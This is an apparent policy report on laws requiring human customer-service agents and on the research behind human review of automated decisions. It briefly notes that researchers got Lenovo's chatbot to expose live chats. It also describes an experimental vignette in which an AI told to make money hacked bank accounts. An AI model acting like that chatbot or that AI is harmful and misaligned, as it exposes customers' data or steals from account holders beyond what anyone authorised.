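A company also complies if it misses the time limits despite using "commercially reasonable and practicable" standards that it designed and intended to achieve compliance. In CalChamber's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), business groups asked legislators to remove the part about design and intention, arguing that a court might have to investigate a company's motives, but legislators kept it. A company that staffs its lines sensibly should be safe if it misses the limits one afternoon, while one that budgets for far fewer agents than it forecasts needing would find it harder to show good faith.

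The law excuses delays caused by emergencies, outages and other events outside the company's control. The 15-minute rule doesn't cover requests by email, web form or voicemail. A company with no telephone service on 1 January 2027 doesn't have to start one, as long as customers can promptly reach an agent some other way. The June version set that date at 1 January 2026, so the change gives companies until the end of 2026 to close a phone line without having to reopen it.

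AB 1609 exempts hospitals, even for billing questions, and customer service lines that only other businesses use. It also exempts phone and water companies for services that already comply with the state utility regulator's rules. Credit bureaus are exempt too, so AB 1609 does not help people reach a bureau when their credit record shows another person's debt.

The bill gives pharmacies a looser limit, allowing them to return a call within one business hour. Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, who wrote the bill, told SFGATE that an hours-long call to a pharmacy inspired it, according to GovTech's *California Lawmakers Consider 15-Minute Mandate for Reaching a Live Agent*.

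Only public prosecutors can enforce AB 1609 directly. The maximum penalty is $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but the law doesn't define a single violation. If each late call counts, 1,000 late calls could cost a company almost $10 million. If prosecutors can only treat a bad month as one violation, the maximum for the first is $5,000, which is negligible for a company with $500 million in revenue. CalChamber asked legislators to rule out counting by call or by customer, but they did not. According to the National Law Review, customers may still be able to sue under California's unfair competition law by citing a breach of AB 1609.

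### How five minutes became 15

Zbur introduced the bill on 20 January 2026. It would have guaranteed access to a real person by chat or phone within five minutes, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Lawmaker proposes guaranteed access to human customer service*. By March it also limited each hold to five minutes and the total to ten. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, accepted in its testimony, *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), that reaching a person can be difficult but called these limits too rigid.

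The 14 April version raised the limit to 15 minutes and the total hold time to an hour, and required only a good-faith effort. GovTech reports that lobbyists had at one point asked for up to an hour to connect a caller. Zbur refused to go beyond 15 minutes because he wanted people who call during their lunch hour to finish before going back to work. The final law doesn't guarantee that, since a company can answer a lunchtime request with an appointment for the next morning.

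The Communications Workers of America's District 9, a union, sponsored the bill, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur's *Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces "Right to Human Customer Service" Act* (2026). The union told legislators that automated systems trap customers in loops of scripted answers, and that being unable to reach help can put someone's health or job at risk. It also argued that the technology threatens its members' jobs. The Assembly committee added that many of those jobs pay well without requiring a degree.

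The union's two aims, solving customers' problems and protecting agents' jobs, can call for different laws. A customer with a wrong bill wants it corrected and may not care whether an agent or a better chatbot does it. An agent's job is safer if more customers ask for a person, even for things that software handles well. Legislators who mainly wanted problems solved could have set a deadline for solving them. AB 1609 requires human contact, which protects jobs more directly than it solves customers' problems.

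Business groups also said that a time limit would make it harder to put urgent calls first. A bank might want to answer a customer whose account a thief is emptying before one asking about opening hours. CalChamber argued that the phone is often the wrong channel for account problems, because customers may need to upload proof of identity and because recordings of calls contain sensitive information. That is a fair point about phones, but chatbots have security problems too. The Assembly committee cites researchers who got Lenovo's customer-service chatbot to give access to live chats.

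InternetWorks, which represents medium-sized internet companies, argued that a company offering a chatbot to even a few users could have to provide human support to all its users, and might replace the chatbot with a page of frequently asked questions to avoid this. The argument was stronger in April, when the bill covered only companies that offered a chatbot. The final law applies whether or not a company offers one, so dropping the chatbot wouldn't remove the duty.

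Under AB 1609, a chatbot may answer first, but a customer can ask for an agent in their first message. CalChamber wanted customers to have this right only if the chatbot had failed to help. Skipping the chatbot probably saves time for people who already know that their problem is unusual, but some people will ask an agent for things the chatbot could have told them in seconds.

### What the agents cost

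Suppose customers contact a hypothetical business 100,000 times a month and ask for a person in 15% of those contacts. If each conversation with an agent takes ten minutes, the business needs 2,500 agent-hours a month. If customers ask for a person in 30% of contacts, it needs 5,000.

Agents also have breaks, training and quiet spells. If they spend three-quarters of their paid time with customers, the business pays for about 3,300 hours in the first case and 6,700 in the second. At $30 an hour, that comes to roughly $100,000 a month in the first case and $200,000 in the second, which is $1 or $2 for each of the 100,000 contacts. Customers who ask for a person probably have harder problems than average. If their calls take 15 minutes, the cost rises by half.

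These totals leave out peaks. Suppose the business is open ten hours a day for 22 days a month. At 15%, it gets about 68 requests an hour on average, enough work for 12 agents who each handle six. Now suppose requests double to 136 in the busiest hour. With *n* agents, the business deals with 6*n* of them in that hour, and the last person to call then waits about

(136 − 6*n*) / 6*n* hours

The table shows how many agents would keep that wait within different limits.

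| Longest wait allowed | Agents needed in the busiest hour |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 21 |
| 15 minutes | 19 |
| 1 hour | 12 |

In this example, going from five minutes to 15 saves only two agents, while the hour that lobbyists asked for would have saved another seven. But with 12 agents, customers would go on waiting for hours after the rush ended. The calculation assumes that calls arrive evenly within the hour and that nobody hangs up, so a real business would need a somewhat different number of agents.

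Appointments can reduce the cost of staffing for peak hours. A business that books some of its busiest-hour callers into quieter hours can manage with close to 12 agents. CalChamber had warned that without callbacks companies would have to staff for peak demand all the time, and the final law largely meets that objection by allowing appointments. But the customer then has to be free when the agent calls.

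The calculation should also include customers' time. If a quick route to a person saves each of the 15,000 customers ten minutes of arguing with a chatbot, they save 2,500 hours in total, as many as the agents spend helping them. The business pays for the agents' hours but not the customers', so it has reason to offer less human help than would be best for the business and its customers combined.

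### Rules elsewhere

Spain's Law 10/2025 on customer service goes further than AB 1609 by also setting deadlines for dealing with complaints. It covers providers of basic services, such as energy and telecoms, and large companies in other sectors. They must offer a person to customers who ask for one, answer 95% of calls within three minutes, and resolve complaints within 15 working days. A company can still meet the complaint deadline by rejecting the complaint.

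Directive (EU) 2023/2673 covers financial services sold at a distance, including online. Freshfields explains that customers can ask for human intervention before they sign the contract and, "in justified cases", afterwards. The main purpose is to help people understand what they are buying. A saver can ask someone to explain a pension plan's charges before choosing it, but may have no right to a person if she later finds an unexpected charge.

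EU countries had to apply the directive from 19 June 2026, though some were late. Wilson reported on 3 July, in *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*, that Ireland's Department of Finance was still implementing new EU rules on human assistance, presumably those in the directive. Wilson writes that "shoppers" will gain the right. If these are the same rules, that is too broad, because the right covers only people buying financial services.

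The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices. Under Article 25, customers who already have a contract could reach a person free of charge if other channels did not work, according to Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026). Article 25 excludes investment services. Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes the right as covering problems in an ongoing contract, so it would not help someone still deciding whether to buy.

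The strength of this right would depend largely on who decides that a chatbot isn't effective. The company could say that its chatbot answered the question, while the customer says the answer was wrong. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* describes the right as belonging to existing customers who can't find a solution, which sounds closer to the customer's view. If a company could make customers prove that the chatbot had failed, it could keep them stuck with the chatbot, which the rule is meant to prevent.

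The penalties would be much larger than California's. techUK's *The Digital Fairness Act* puts the maximum at 4% of a company's turnover in the country concerned, or 6% of its worldwide turnover in certain cases handled by the Commission. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) says the rules would apply 12 months after entering into force. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the rules.

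If they do, Spain might have to change its law. Legal 500 explains that the regulation would set all the rules within its scope, except in a few narrow areas where countries could go further. It isn't yet clear whether a three-minute limit on phone calls would fall in one of those areas.

New York City proposed a rule on 20 October 2026 that would require businesses to offer a single button or command for reaching a person, PYMNTS reports. They would also have to keep records of every automated interaction for three years. Those records could show whether customers pressed the button and what happened next.

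The US Keep Call Centers in America bill, which two senators introduced in 2025, is at least as much about where the jobs are as about whether customers get help. According to a description quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, agents, human or AI, would have to disclose where they are or that they are AI, and transfer customers to a call centre in the United States on request. The transfer would satisfy the request even if the overseas agent could have fixed the problem and the US agent couldn't.

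| Rule | Status | When a customer can ask for a person | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, Law 10/2025 | In force since December 2025, with a year for companies to adapt | On request | Three minutes for 95% of calls; 15 working days for complaints |
| Directive (EU) 2023/2673 | Adopted; applies from 19 June 2026 through national laws | Before buying a financial service online; afterwards only in justified cases | None comparable to California's |
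| California, AB 1609 | Adopted; applies from 1 January 2027 | On request, in business hours | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
| EU Digital Fairness Act, Article 25 | Proposed 11 November 2026 | After the contract, if other channels are not effective | Not mentioned in the summaries by Legal 500 and techUK |
| New York City rule | Proposed 20 October 2026 | By a single button or command | Not mentioned by PYMNTS |
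| US Keep Call Centers in America bill | Proposed 2025, not passed | On request, for an agent in the United States | Not mentioned in the committee's description |

### What customers tell surveys

Most of the evidence legislators in Sacramento saw came from opinion surveys. The Assembly committee cited the polling company Ipsos, which found that 35% of people thought chatbots solved their problems effectively and 88% preferred to talk to a human. The Senate committee cited a survey by Data for Progress in which 70% of Americans found automated phone systems frustrating. Neither committee reported how people fared when they reached an agent.

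Some of the other figures come from businesses with a commercial interest. The Assembly committee's estimate that 80% of companies use or plan to use customer-service chatbots comes from ChatMaxima, a chatbot vendor, which benefits if companies think all their competitors have one. The Senate committee quotes a company's own survey of 594 consumers, which found that 81% would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately.

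Its more useful finding is that only 16% of that 81%, or about 13% of everyone asked, said they would wait 11 minutes or more. If people behave roughly as they answered, a company could keep waits just under California's 15-minute limit and still lose most callers before an agent picked up. The company's average waiting time might even look good, depending on whether it counted the people who hung up.

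Companies often judge a chatbot by the share of conversations it finishes without passing them to a person. This measure counts a customer who gave up the same as one who got a refund. Vendors' pricing can make the problem worse. PYMNTS reports that Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. That protects its clients from paying for a chatbot that failed, but it also means Zendesk earns more when fewer customers reach an agent.

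### Agents with an AI assistant

The best-known field study, *Generative AI at Work* by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025), followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that sells business software. The company gradually gave agents an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats, which they could use, edit or ignore. This gradual rollout let the researchers compare agents who had the assistant with those still waiting for it.

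Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents worked faster and better. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly, perhaps because they followed suggestions that were worse than what they would have written. Customers were more polite and asked for a manager less often.

Customers may have asked for a manager less often because agents solved more problems themselves, or because more fluent replies persuaded them to stop asking. The rise in resolved problems supports the first explanation, although an agent can mark a problem as resolved even if the customer disagrees.

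If the same gain applied to the business with 100,000 contacts, its 2,500 agent-hours would fall to about 2,200. So AI can make a right to reach a person cheaper to provide. The gain might be larger now, because the assistant dates from 2020 and 2021 and today's models are far more capable. It might also be smaller, because modern chatbots handle many of the routine questions that used to reach inexperienced agents. Every customer in the study had a human agent, so the study doesn't show whether people do better with an agent than with a chatbot alone.

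### Two companies that changed course

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It said that customers got an answer in under two minutes, compared with 11 before, and were as satisfied as with human agents. These were Klarna's own figures, and it had an interest in impressing investors. Human agents also presumably took the harder cases, which would explain some of the difference in times.

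In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always speak to a person. It kept its chatbot, which it said later that year was doing the work of 853 agents. Klarna seems to have concluded that the chatbot could handle most chats but that the remaining customers still needed a person.

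In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, announced that it would cut 45 customer-service roles after introducing an AI system to answer calls. The bank said the system had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the roles were not redundant, and offered the employees their jobs back.

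Even using the bank's own figure, a rough calculation would have raised doubts about cutting 45 roles. If each call lasts ten minutes, 2,000 calls take about 333 hours, a week's work for 11 people who each spend 30 hours on the phone. The average call would have had to last about 40 minutes to justify the cuts.

Klarna brought agents back because of the quality of its service, and Commonwealth Bank did so after a dispute with a union. Neither did it because a law gave customers a right to reach a person. This suggests that competition and labour relations can sometimes bring agents back without a mandate. They are less likely to work where customers can't easily leave, as with an energy supplier or a bank that holds someone's mortgage. Two cases also can't show how common such reversals are, because reporters have less to write about when automation succeeds.

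### How to tell whether a mandate works

None of these studies and surveys measured the effect of a legal right to reach a person. AB 1609 can't measurably affect service before it applies in January 2027, and Spanish companies had until late December 2026 to adapt. The findings about Klarna or AI-assisted agents can't show the effect of such a right, because a company that chooses to hire more agents may organise them quite differently from one that does the minimum a law requires.

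Waiting times would be the easiest outcome to measure, but a company can shorten them by hiring agents who only answer and apologise. Researchers would do better to follow each customer from the first message until the problem was solved or he gave up. For the man with the €90 coat, they would record whether he got his money back, how many times he made contact, and how long it took. They should also count how often agents overturned the chatbot's refusals. If agents almost never did, they either lacked authority or had few mistakes to correct, and checking a sample of old complaints could show which.

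Researchers would then need customers without the right. AB 1609 covers people with a California address on their account, so researchers could compare these customers with the same company's customers in Nevada before and after January 2027. The comparison would fail if companies changed their service nationwide, as the National Law Review advises retailers to consider. Nevadans would then get faster service too, and the law would look useless even if it had worked well.

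Comparing companies just above and just below $500 million in revenue would avoid this problem, as long as the smaller ones didn't copy the larger ones. But the data would be hard to get, because AB 1609 doesn't require companies to keep or publish records of who asked for a person, how long they waited or whether anyone helped them. Researchers would have to rely on companies that volunteered their records, and those with the worst service would have the least reason to do so.

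## Responsibility, dignity and blame

A customer who was overcharged mainly wants the money back. But someone applying for a loan or awaiting sentencing may want a person to decide, even if software would be just as accurate. Several arguments for this preference don't assume that people make fewer mistakes, so error counts alone can't refute them, though they have other weaknesses.

### Four arguments that don't depend on accuracy

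One argument for a human decision-maker is that anyone with power over another person should consider whatever is relevant to her case. Software uses only the information it has fields for, which may leave out something relevant. On this view, the decision should therefore be made by a person, who can recognise an unexpected reason. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives a medical example. Software that estimates the risk of a treatment may assume that the patient can have a blood transfusion, but a Jehovah's Witness would refuse one. A doctor who talks to her will know to adjust the estimate. Listening also improves accuracy in this case, but defenders of the argument think people should be heard even when it doesn't change the decision.

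But the hearing can come after the first decision. Cohen, Babic and Gerke (2023), in *How AI can Learn from the Law*, propose bringing in human experts only on appeal. If 60 of 1,000 applicants object, a bank could then listen properly to those 60 instead of glancing at every file. This works less well for someone who is in jail or can't pay the rent while waiting for an appeal. Software can also now read a letter explaining a missed payment, so it depends less on fixed fields than it used to.

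The argument from mercy is that any fixed rule will sometimes be too harsh, so a person must have the power to spare someone. Sparing someone is a moral choice that the chooser must answer for, and software can't make such a choice. A legislature could lower every risk score for defendants under 21, but that would only be a milder fixed rule. Green cites Binns, who holds that individual justice requires human judgment when a decision involves ethics and context. Green also concedes, citing Huq, that a general right to a human decision may be unwise.

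Judges can show mercy unequally. In Kentucky, lenient bail recommendations helped Black defendants less than white defendants with the same scores. The freedom to be lenient also usually allows judges to be harsh. The law could let them depart from a recommendation only in the defendant's favour, but they could still spare some defendants and not others for bad reasons.

A third argument is that people who exercise power over others owe them reasons that they can examine and dispute. Software often can't give such reasons and a person can, so a person should decide. Crootof and her colleagues point out that someone who has lost her job or been refused parole needs reasons to work out whether to accept the decision or fight it.

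The reasons a person gives for a decision may not be the real ones. A loan officer who refuses an application because of a low score, without knowing what lowered it, can only guess at the reasons. The applicant needs to know what actually counted against her, and American law already entitles her to specific reasons whether or not a person made the decision.

When a decision wrongs someone, somebody should answer for it. The last argument for requiring a human decision-maker is that software can't do this, because it can't apologise or lose its job. But the person or company that answers for a decision need not have made it. A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay for its chatbot's mistake, though no employee had approved the chatbot's answer. The SEC fined Knight Capital for its faulty trading software, though no employee had approved the four million trades it made. Adding a human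 decision-maker can even make accountability worse if she gets the blame for something she couldn't control.

### Do people find human decisions fairer?

Research on human oversight tends to focus on the person using the software. Ji (2026) criticizes this focus in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* and thinks researchers should also ask whether the person being judged has room to understand and question the decision. In a smaller set of experiments, researchers do ask people how they want others to judge them.

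In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather have evaluate them. They randomly varied who made the decision, how many qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected, and which safeguards it offered, so that they could estimate how much each feature changed the chance that someone chose a system.

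| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens applicants, then a human decides among the rest | 25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human reviews rejections on appeal | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
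| The system gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits it for bias | 6.8 |

Job seekers valued having a human decide about as much as a two-thirds cut in wrongful rejections. They also valued it more than the right to appeal, which counts against Cohen's proposal if the aim is to satisfy applicants.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether people value these safeguards only because they fix mistakes. If an appeal corrects 40% of wrongful rejections, it would help four of every 100 qualified applicants when the system wrongly rejects 10% of them, and 12 when it wrongly rejects 30%. An applicant who cared only about mistakes should value the appeal far more in the second case. In the experiment, participants hardly changed how much they valued an appeal as the error rate rose. Their preference for human involvement didn't grow either, and was slightly weaker when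 the system made the most mistakes.

In the version where the AI screens applicants first, no person sees the applications it rejects, so the human can't correct wrongful rejections. Yet job seekers valued this version almost as much as the one where a human decides every case. They may have cared about something other than errors, or they may not have noticed the difference. The choices were also hypothetical, and the safeguards appeared to cost nothing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people might have doubted that appeals work in a system that makes many mistakes, which would also keep the value they placed on an appeal flat.

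Earlier studies differ on whether involving a human makes an automated decision seem fairer. Lavanchy and colleagues (2023) found that applicants rated fully algorithmic hiring as less fair than hiring that involved a human, with performance held constant. But in a loan scenario tested by Yurrita and colleagues (2023), adding a human supervisor did not affect how fair people found the process, although they valued explanations and being able to contest the decision. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) discusses such a finding and suggests that oversight alone may not be enough. Wang and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the difference: their job seekers read that a human would decide, while the loan applicants read only that a human would supervise. Lyons and colleagues (2022) found that rejected borrowers cared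 more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out.

### Feeling heard and getting the right answer

None of these experiments shows that people got better decisions. Applicants can prefer a process that makes more mistakes, and the Swiss students who could adjust a model's estimates felt more confident but became less accurate. A bank should therefore report applicants' satisfaction and its error rate separately, because satisfaction can rise even when the bank makes more errors.

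Satisfaction is also a poor test of whether someone had a real hearing. In a 1990 experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, people rated a decision as fairer if they could give their views, even when it was too late to change the decision. This may show that being listened to matters in itself. It also means that a bank could raise its fairness ratings by having a sympathetic employee listen to applicants after its decision is final. If applicants have a right to a hearing, a sham hearing does not respect that right, even if it pleases them. An applicant who loses after a careful hearing may be furious, but her anger doesn't show that the hearing was unfair.

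### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology's reputation. The title compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve jammed open and let cooling water drain out. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level the operators needed, and the reading they used instead misled them into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe but hadn't shut down the reactor to fix it. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page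 headline blaming it mainly on human error.

The operators made mistakes, and Elish doesn't deny it. She objects that the blame didn't also reach the people who had designed the control room or neglected the maintenance. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Within days the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault, and did not rule out charges against the driver. A preliminary federal report later found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's automatic braking was off. The driver may also have been looking at her phone, so both she and Uber could have been at fault.

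Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a radiation-therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that its operators could notice the fault only through patients' complaints of pain. The accidents also became public only after months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects moral crumple zones to form when an accident gets immediate publicity and the operator seems to have been able to prevent it.

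Crootof and her colleagues describe a case in which an organisation blamed the operator and kept the system. In 2017 the American destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with another ship, killing ten sailors. The destroyer's new touch-screen controls had let helmsmen transfer steering from one station to another without realising it. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed almost half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers.

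### Two minutes a file

Suppose a bank's software decides 1,000 loan applications a week and gets 100 of them wrong. One reviewer must sign every decision. A proper check takes ten minutes, but she has two minutes for each file, or about 33 hours in all. She also has a target of approving at least 98% of the software's decisions unchanged.

She could use her 33 hours to check 200 files properly and sign the other 800 unread. If she caught every error in those 200, she would correct about 20 of the 100 wrong decisions, which is all her target allows, and the other 80 would go out with her signature. She could instead spend two minutes on every file and look for obvious slips, but she could still change only 20 decisions under her target.

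Suppose a newspaper reports that the bank has been refusing creditworthy applicants from one neighbourhood. The bank's records show that the reviewer approved every refusal, and the bank can truthfully say she had authority to change any of them. The software company can point to its manual, which tells banks to have a person check each result. The applicants' files don't mention the two minutes or the 98% target.

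The reviewer's position is closer to that of the Three Mile Island operators than that of the Therac-25 operators. She can see the output and knows that some of it must be wrong, but she lacks the time and permission to act. She isn't blameless, since she could have complained about the target or refused to sign files she hadn't read. But she could not have corrected most of the errors. Proper checks would take about 167 hours a week, which would require five reviewers. The bank saves four salaries by employing only one, and she takes the blame for the errors she misses.

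### Whom people blame

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with bank-loan scenarios. A two-member team made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, and it was unclear which member had caused it. The researchers told some participants that both members were human and others that one was an AI.

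People held an employee more responsible for a serious mistake when the employee's teammate was an AI rather than another human. In an experiment with 602 people, the employee's responsibility averaged 66 on a 100-point scale alongside an AI and 51 alongside a human. In another experiment, participants who imagined being the employee gave themselves 56 points alongside an AI and 45 alongside a human. Participants saw the AI as having less autonomy, which seems to explain the effect. They may be right that a machine following instructions bears little responsibility, which is a reason to consider the role of whoever gave the instructions as well as the employee's.

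The researchers did not register these experiments in advance, and other studies suggest the opposite. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes one in which 50 participants judged a case where a user told an AI to make money and it hacked bank accounts. They blamed the AI more than the user. Unlike a loan officer who signs a decision, that user had given a harmless-sounding instruction and took no part in the decision itself. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reviews experiments on cars with similarly mixed results. It also cites a study suggesting that blame and compensation can fall on different people. Participants held both developers and users responsible for harm a machine had caused, but expected developers to pay more.

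Limiting what a reviewer can do doesn't seem to make her hold the designers more responsible. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people supervised a simulated drone through ten emergencies. A support system offered them six, four, two or only one action. Participants with fewer choices held the AI and its developer no more responsible than those with six did.

### How oversight can protect a bad system

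Green argues that laws requiring human oversight make this misplaced blame more likely. They let an agency praise an algorithm for being better than people, then defend it by saying that people check it. For example, Austria's public employment service promoted an algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when critics raised concerns.

After a wrong face-recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent Black man, the three companies behind the system blamed the officers' investigation. So did the police chief, who said the detective and a commanding officer had faced discipline. The chief himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to deploy such a system.

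He also thinks that oversight makes it easier to adopt a bad system. If an agency expects its staff to override an algorithm often, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it. The promise of a human check lets it postpone that choice. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) describes a related habit, named by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies reassure the public by mentioning a human in the loop without showing that the person has any effect. The paper adds that a proposed EU law on liability for AI, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to claim that one did.

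Green's examples show that organisations shift blame in this way, but they don't show how much of this the oversight rules cause. The companies in Detroit would probably have blamed the police under any law. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare agencies that have such rules with similar agencies that don't, and see which adopt worse systems. Courts and regulators can also refuse to let a company pass on the blame, as the rulings against Air Canada and Knight show. Green's argument is strongest where the law treats a person's signature as sufficient. His remedy is to make agencies justify an algorithm publicly before they use it.

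### Nine jobs for the person in the loop

Much of Green's case rests on evidence that people are bad at correcting algorithms. Crootof and her colleagues reply, in effect, that correction is only one thing legislators may want from a person. They list nine roles and note that some may make a system less accurate. The right-hand column below applies each role to the bank.

| Role | What the person is for | What would show failure at the bank |
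|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixing errors and bias, and fitting decisions to unusual cases | Review leaves as many errors as before |
| Resilience | Taking over or stopping the system when it breaks down | She can't stop a faulty system |
| Justificatory | Giving reasons | Her reasons aren't the real ones |
| Dignitary | Protecting the dignity of the people affected | Nobody with power listens to applicants |
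| Accountability | Bearing liability or censure | She is punished for errors she couldn't prevent |
| Stand-in | Showing that someone has acted, or representing human values | She signs files unread |
| Friction | Slowing automated decisions down | A fault spreads before anyone notices |
| "Warm body" | Preserving human jobs | The bank cuts the jobs anyway |
| Interface | Helping people deal with the system | Applicants can't reach her or understand her |

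A requirement can therefore fail at one role and succeed at another. Suppose a benefits officer corrects no more errors than she introduces, but meets every claimant and explains each refusal honestly. She doesn't improve accuracy, but she may still be worth her salary because she hears claimants and gives them reasons. The bank's two-minute reviewer, by contrast, corrects few errors and has no time to hear applicants or find out why the software refused them, so she fails at most of the other roles too. A legislator who can't justify requiring this reviewer's sign-off on grounds of accuracy can't justify it just by appealing to dignity.

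Crootof and her colleagues observe that policymakers rarely say which role they want the human to play. This makes a requirement hard to evaluate, because its defenders can switch to another role when the evidence goes against them. Naming the role in advance would prevent this and expose conflicts between roles. For example, an official who hears every claimant at length adds friction, which is useful if the system is faulty but harmful when people need the money this week.

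Even when human review reduces errors, many can remain. Michigan used software called MIDAS to accuse people of unemployment fraud, sometimes with no human involvement. It sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often didn't check, and took money from their wages and tax refunds if they didn't reply. A later audit found that 93% of the fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have been different to begin with, so the gap isn't an exact measure of the reviewers' effect. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to have a person involved in every finding of fraud.

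### Which jobs the rules protect

There is a serious argument for the "warm body" role, though the term sounds like an insult. Losing a job does a worker great harm, and companies that automate have little reason to take that harm into account. A law that reserves some tasks for people would make companies keep some of those jobs. Unions made this argument for California's AB 1609, and Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, finds that it motivates many recent American bills. She adds that there is still no clear evidence that AI is replacing jobs on a large scale.

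One objection is that a law can save a job title without saving most of the work. Suppose loan officers used to spend an hour on each of 1,000 applications. If software takes over and the law requires only a two-minute sign-off, 1,000 hours of work become about 33. The few officers who remain have a duller job and may lose the skills needed to spot mistakes. Khan warns that such deskilling can eventually lower pay, and cites researchers who use the term "augmentation-washing" for presenting it as help for workers. Library cataloguers already face this prospect. *To Err Is Human, to Detect Errors Is Human-in-the-Loop* compares their future role to the squiggly red line under a misspelled word.

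Khan sorts the American bills into four types, and the differences matter for this objection. The first type, simple review laws such as Virginia's on criminal justice, requires only some human involvement. The second gives workers control over the software. An early version of a California bill on critical infrastructure, SB 1011, would also have banned performance measures that push workers to accept the software's recommendations. The bank's 98% target is such a measure. The third type requires the person to gather her own evidence. California's SB 947, for example, would require this before an employer acts on an algorithm's advice about hiring, promoting or firing someone. The last type reserves whole tasks for people, as an Illinois bill would do for nursing assessments and care plans.

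California's AB 2575 addresses the moral crumple zone by protecting health workers from liability when an AI system causes harm. That is fair to a nurse who couldn't have known the system was wrong. But an injured patient still needs someone to sue, so the protection works only if the hospital or software company remains liable.

The stronger types preserve more real work, but they cost more. If loan officers had to spend half an hour per application gathering their own evidence, the bank would need 500 hours for its 1,000 applications instead of 33. Borrowers would probably pay for some of that through higher interest rates. If the officers decided less accurately than the software, they would also wrongly refuse some applicants.

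## Ways to make human review more effective

Making loan officers gather their own evidence for every application can stop them from copying the computer's recommendation, but it takes a lot of time. Researchers have tried quicker methods, such as hiding the recommendation for half a minute or having the computer explain it. Some of these methods help people reject wrong recommendations, but they can also lead people to reject correct ones, and a few have made over-reliance worse.

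### Thinking before seeing the answer

A cognitive forcing function is a change to a task that interrupts a person's habitual response and makes her reason. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). A loan officer might have to record her own decision before seeing the automated score, or read the file while she waits for it.

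In an early study, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested different ways of showing people an AI's advice. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, click a button to see it, or give their own answer first, which they could then change.

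When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its answer immediately agreed with it 64% of the time, compared with 48% under the three forcing designs. Forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. But people with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing recovered a little less than half of the lost accuracy.

Across all the questions, participants found the right ingredient about as often with forcing (57%) as without it (56%), so they must have done worse with forcing when the AI was right. The averages imply that they got about 33% of those questions wrong with forcing and about 28% without it, though some people with the button may never have looked at the AI's answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, also point out that forcing reduced reliance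 on correct advice. By the accuracy test, the detection rate had to be three times the false override rate to beat the AI alone, but it was lower than the false override rate in both groups.

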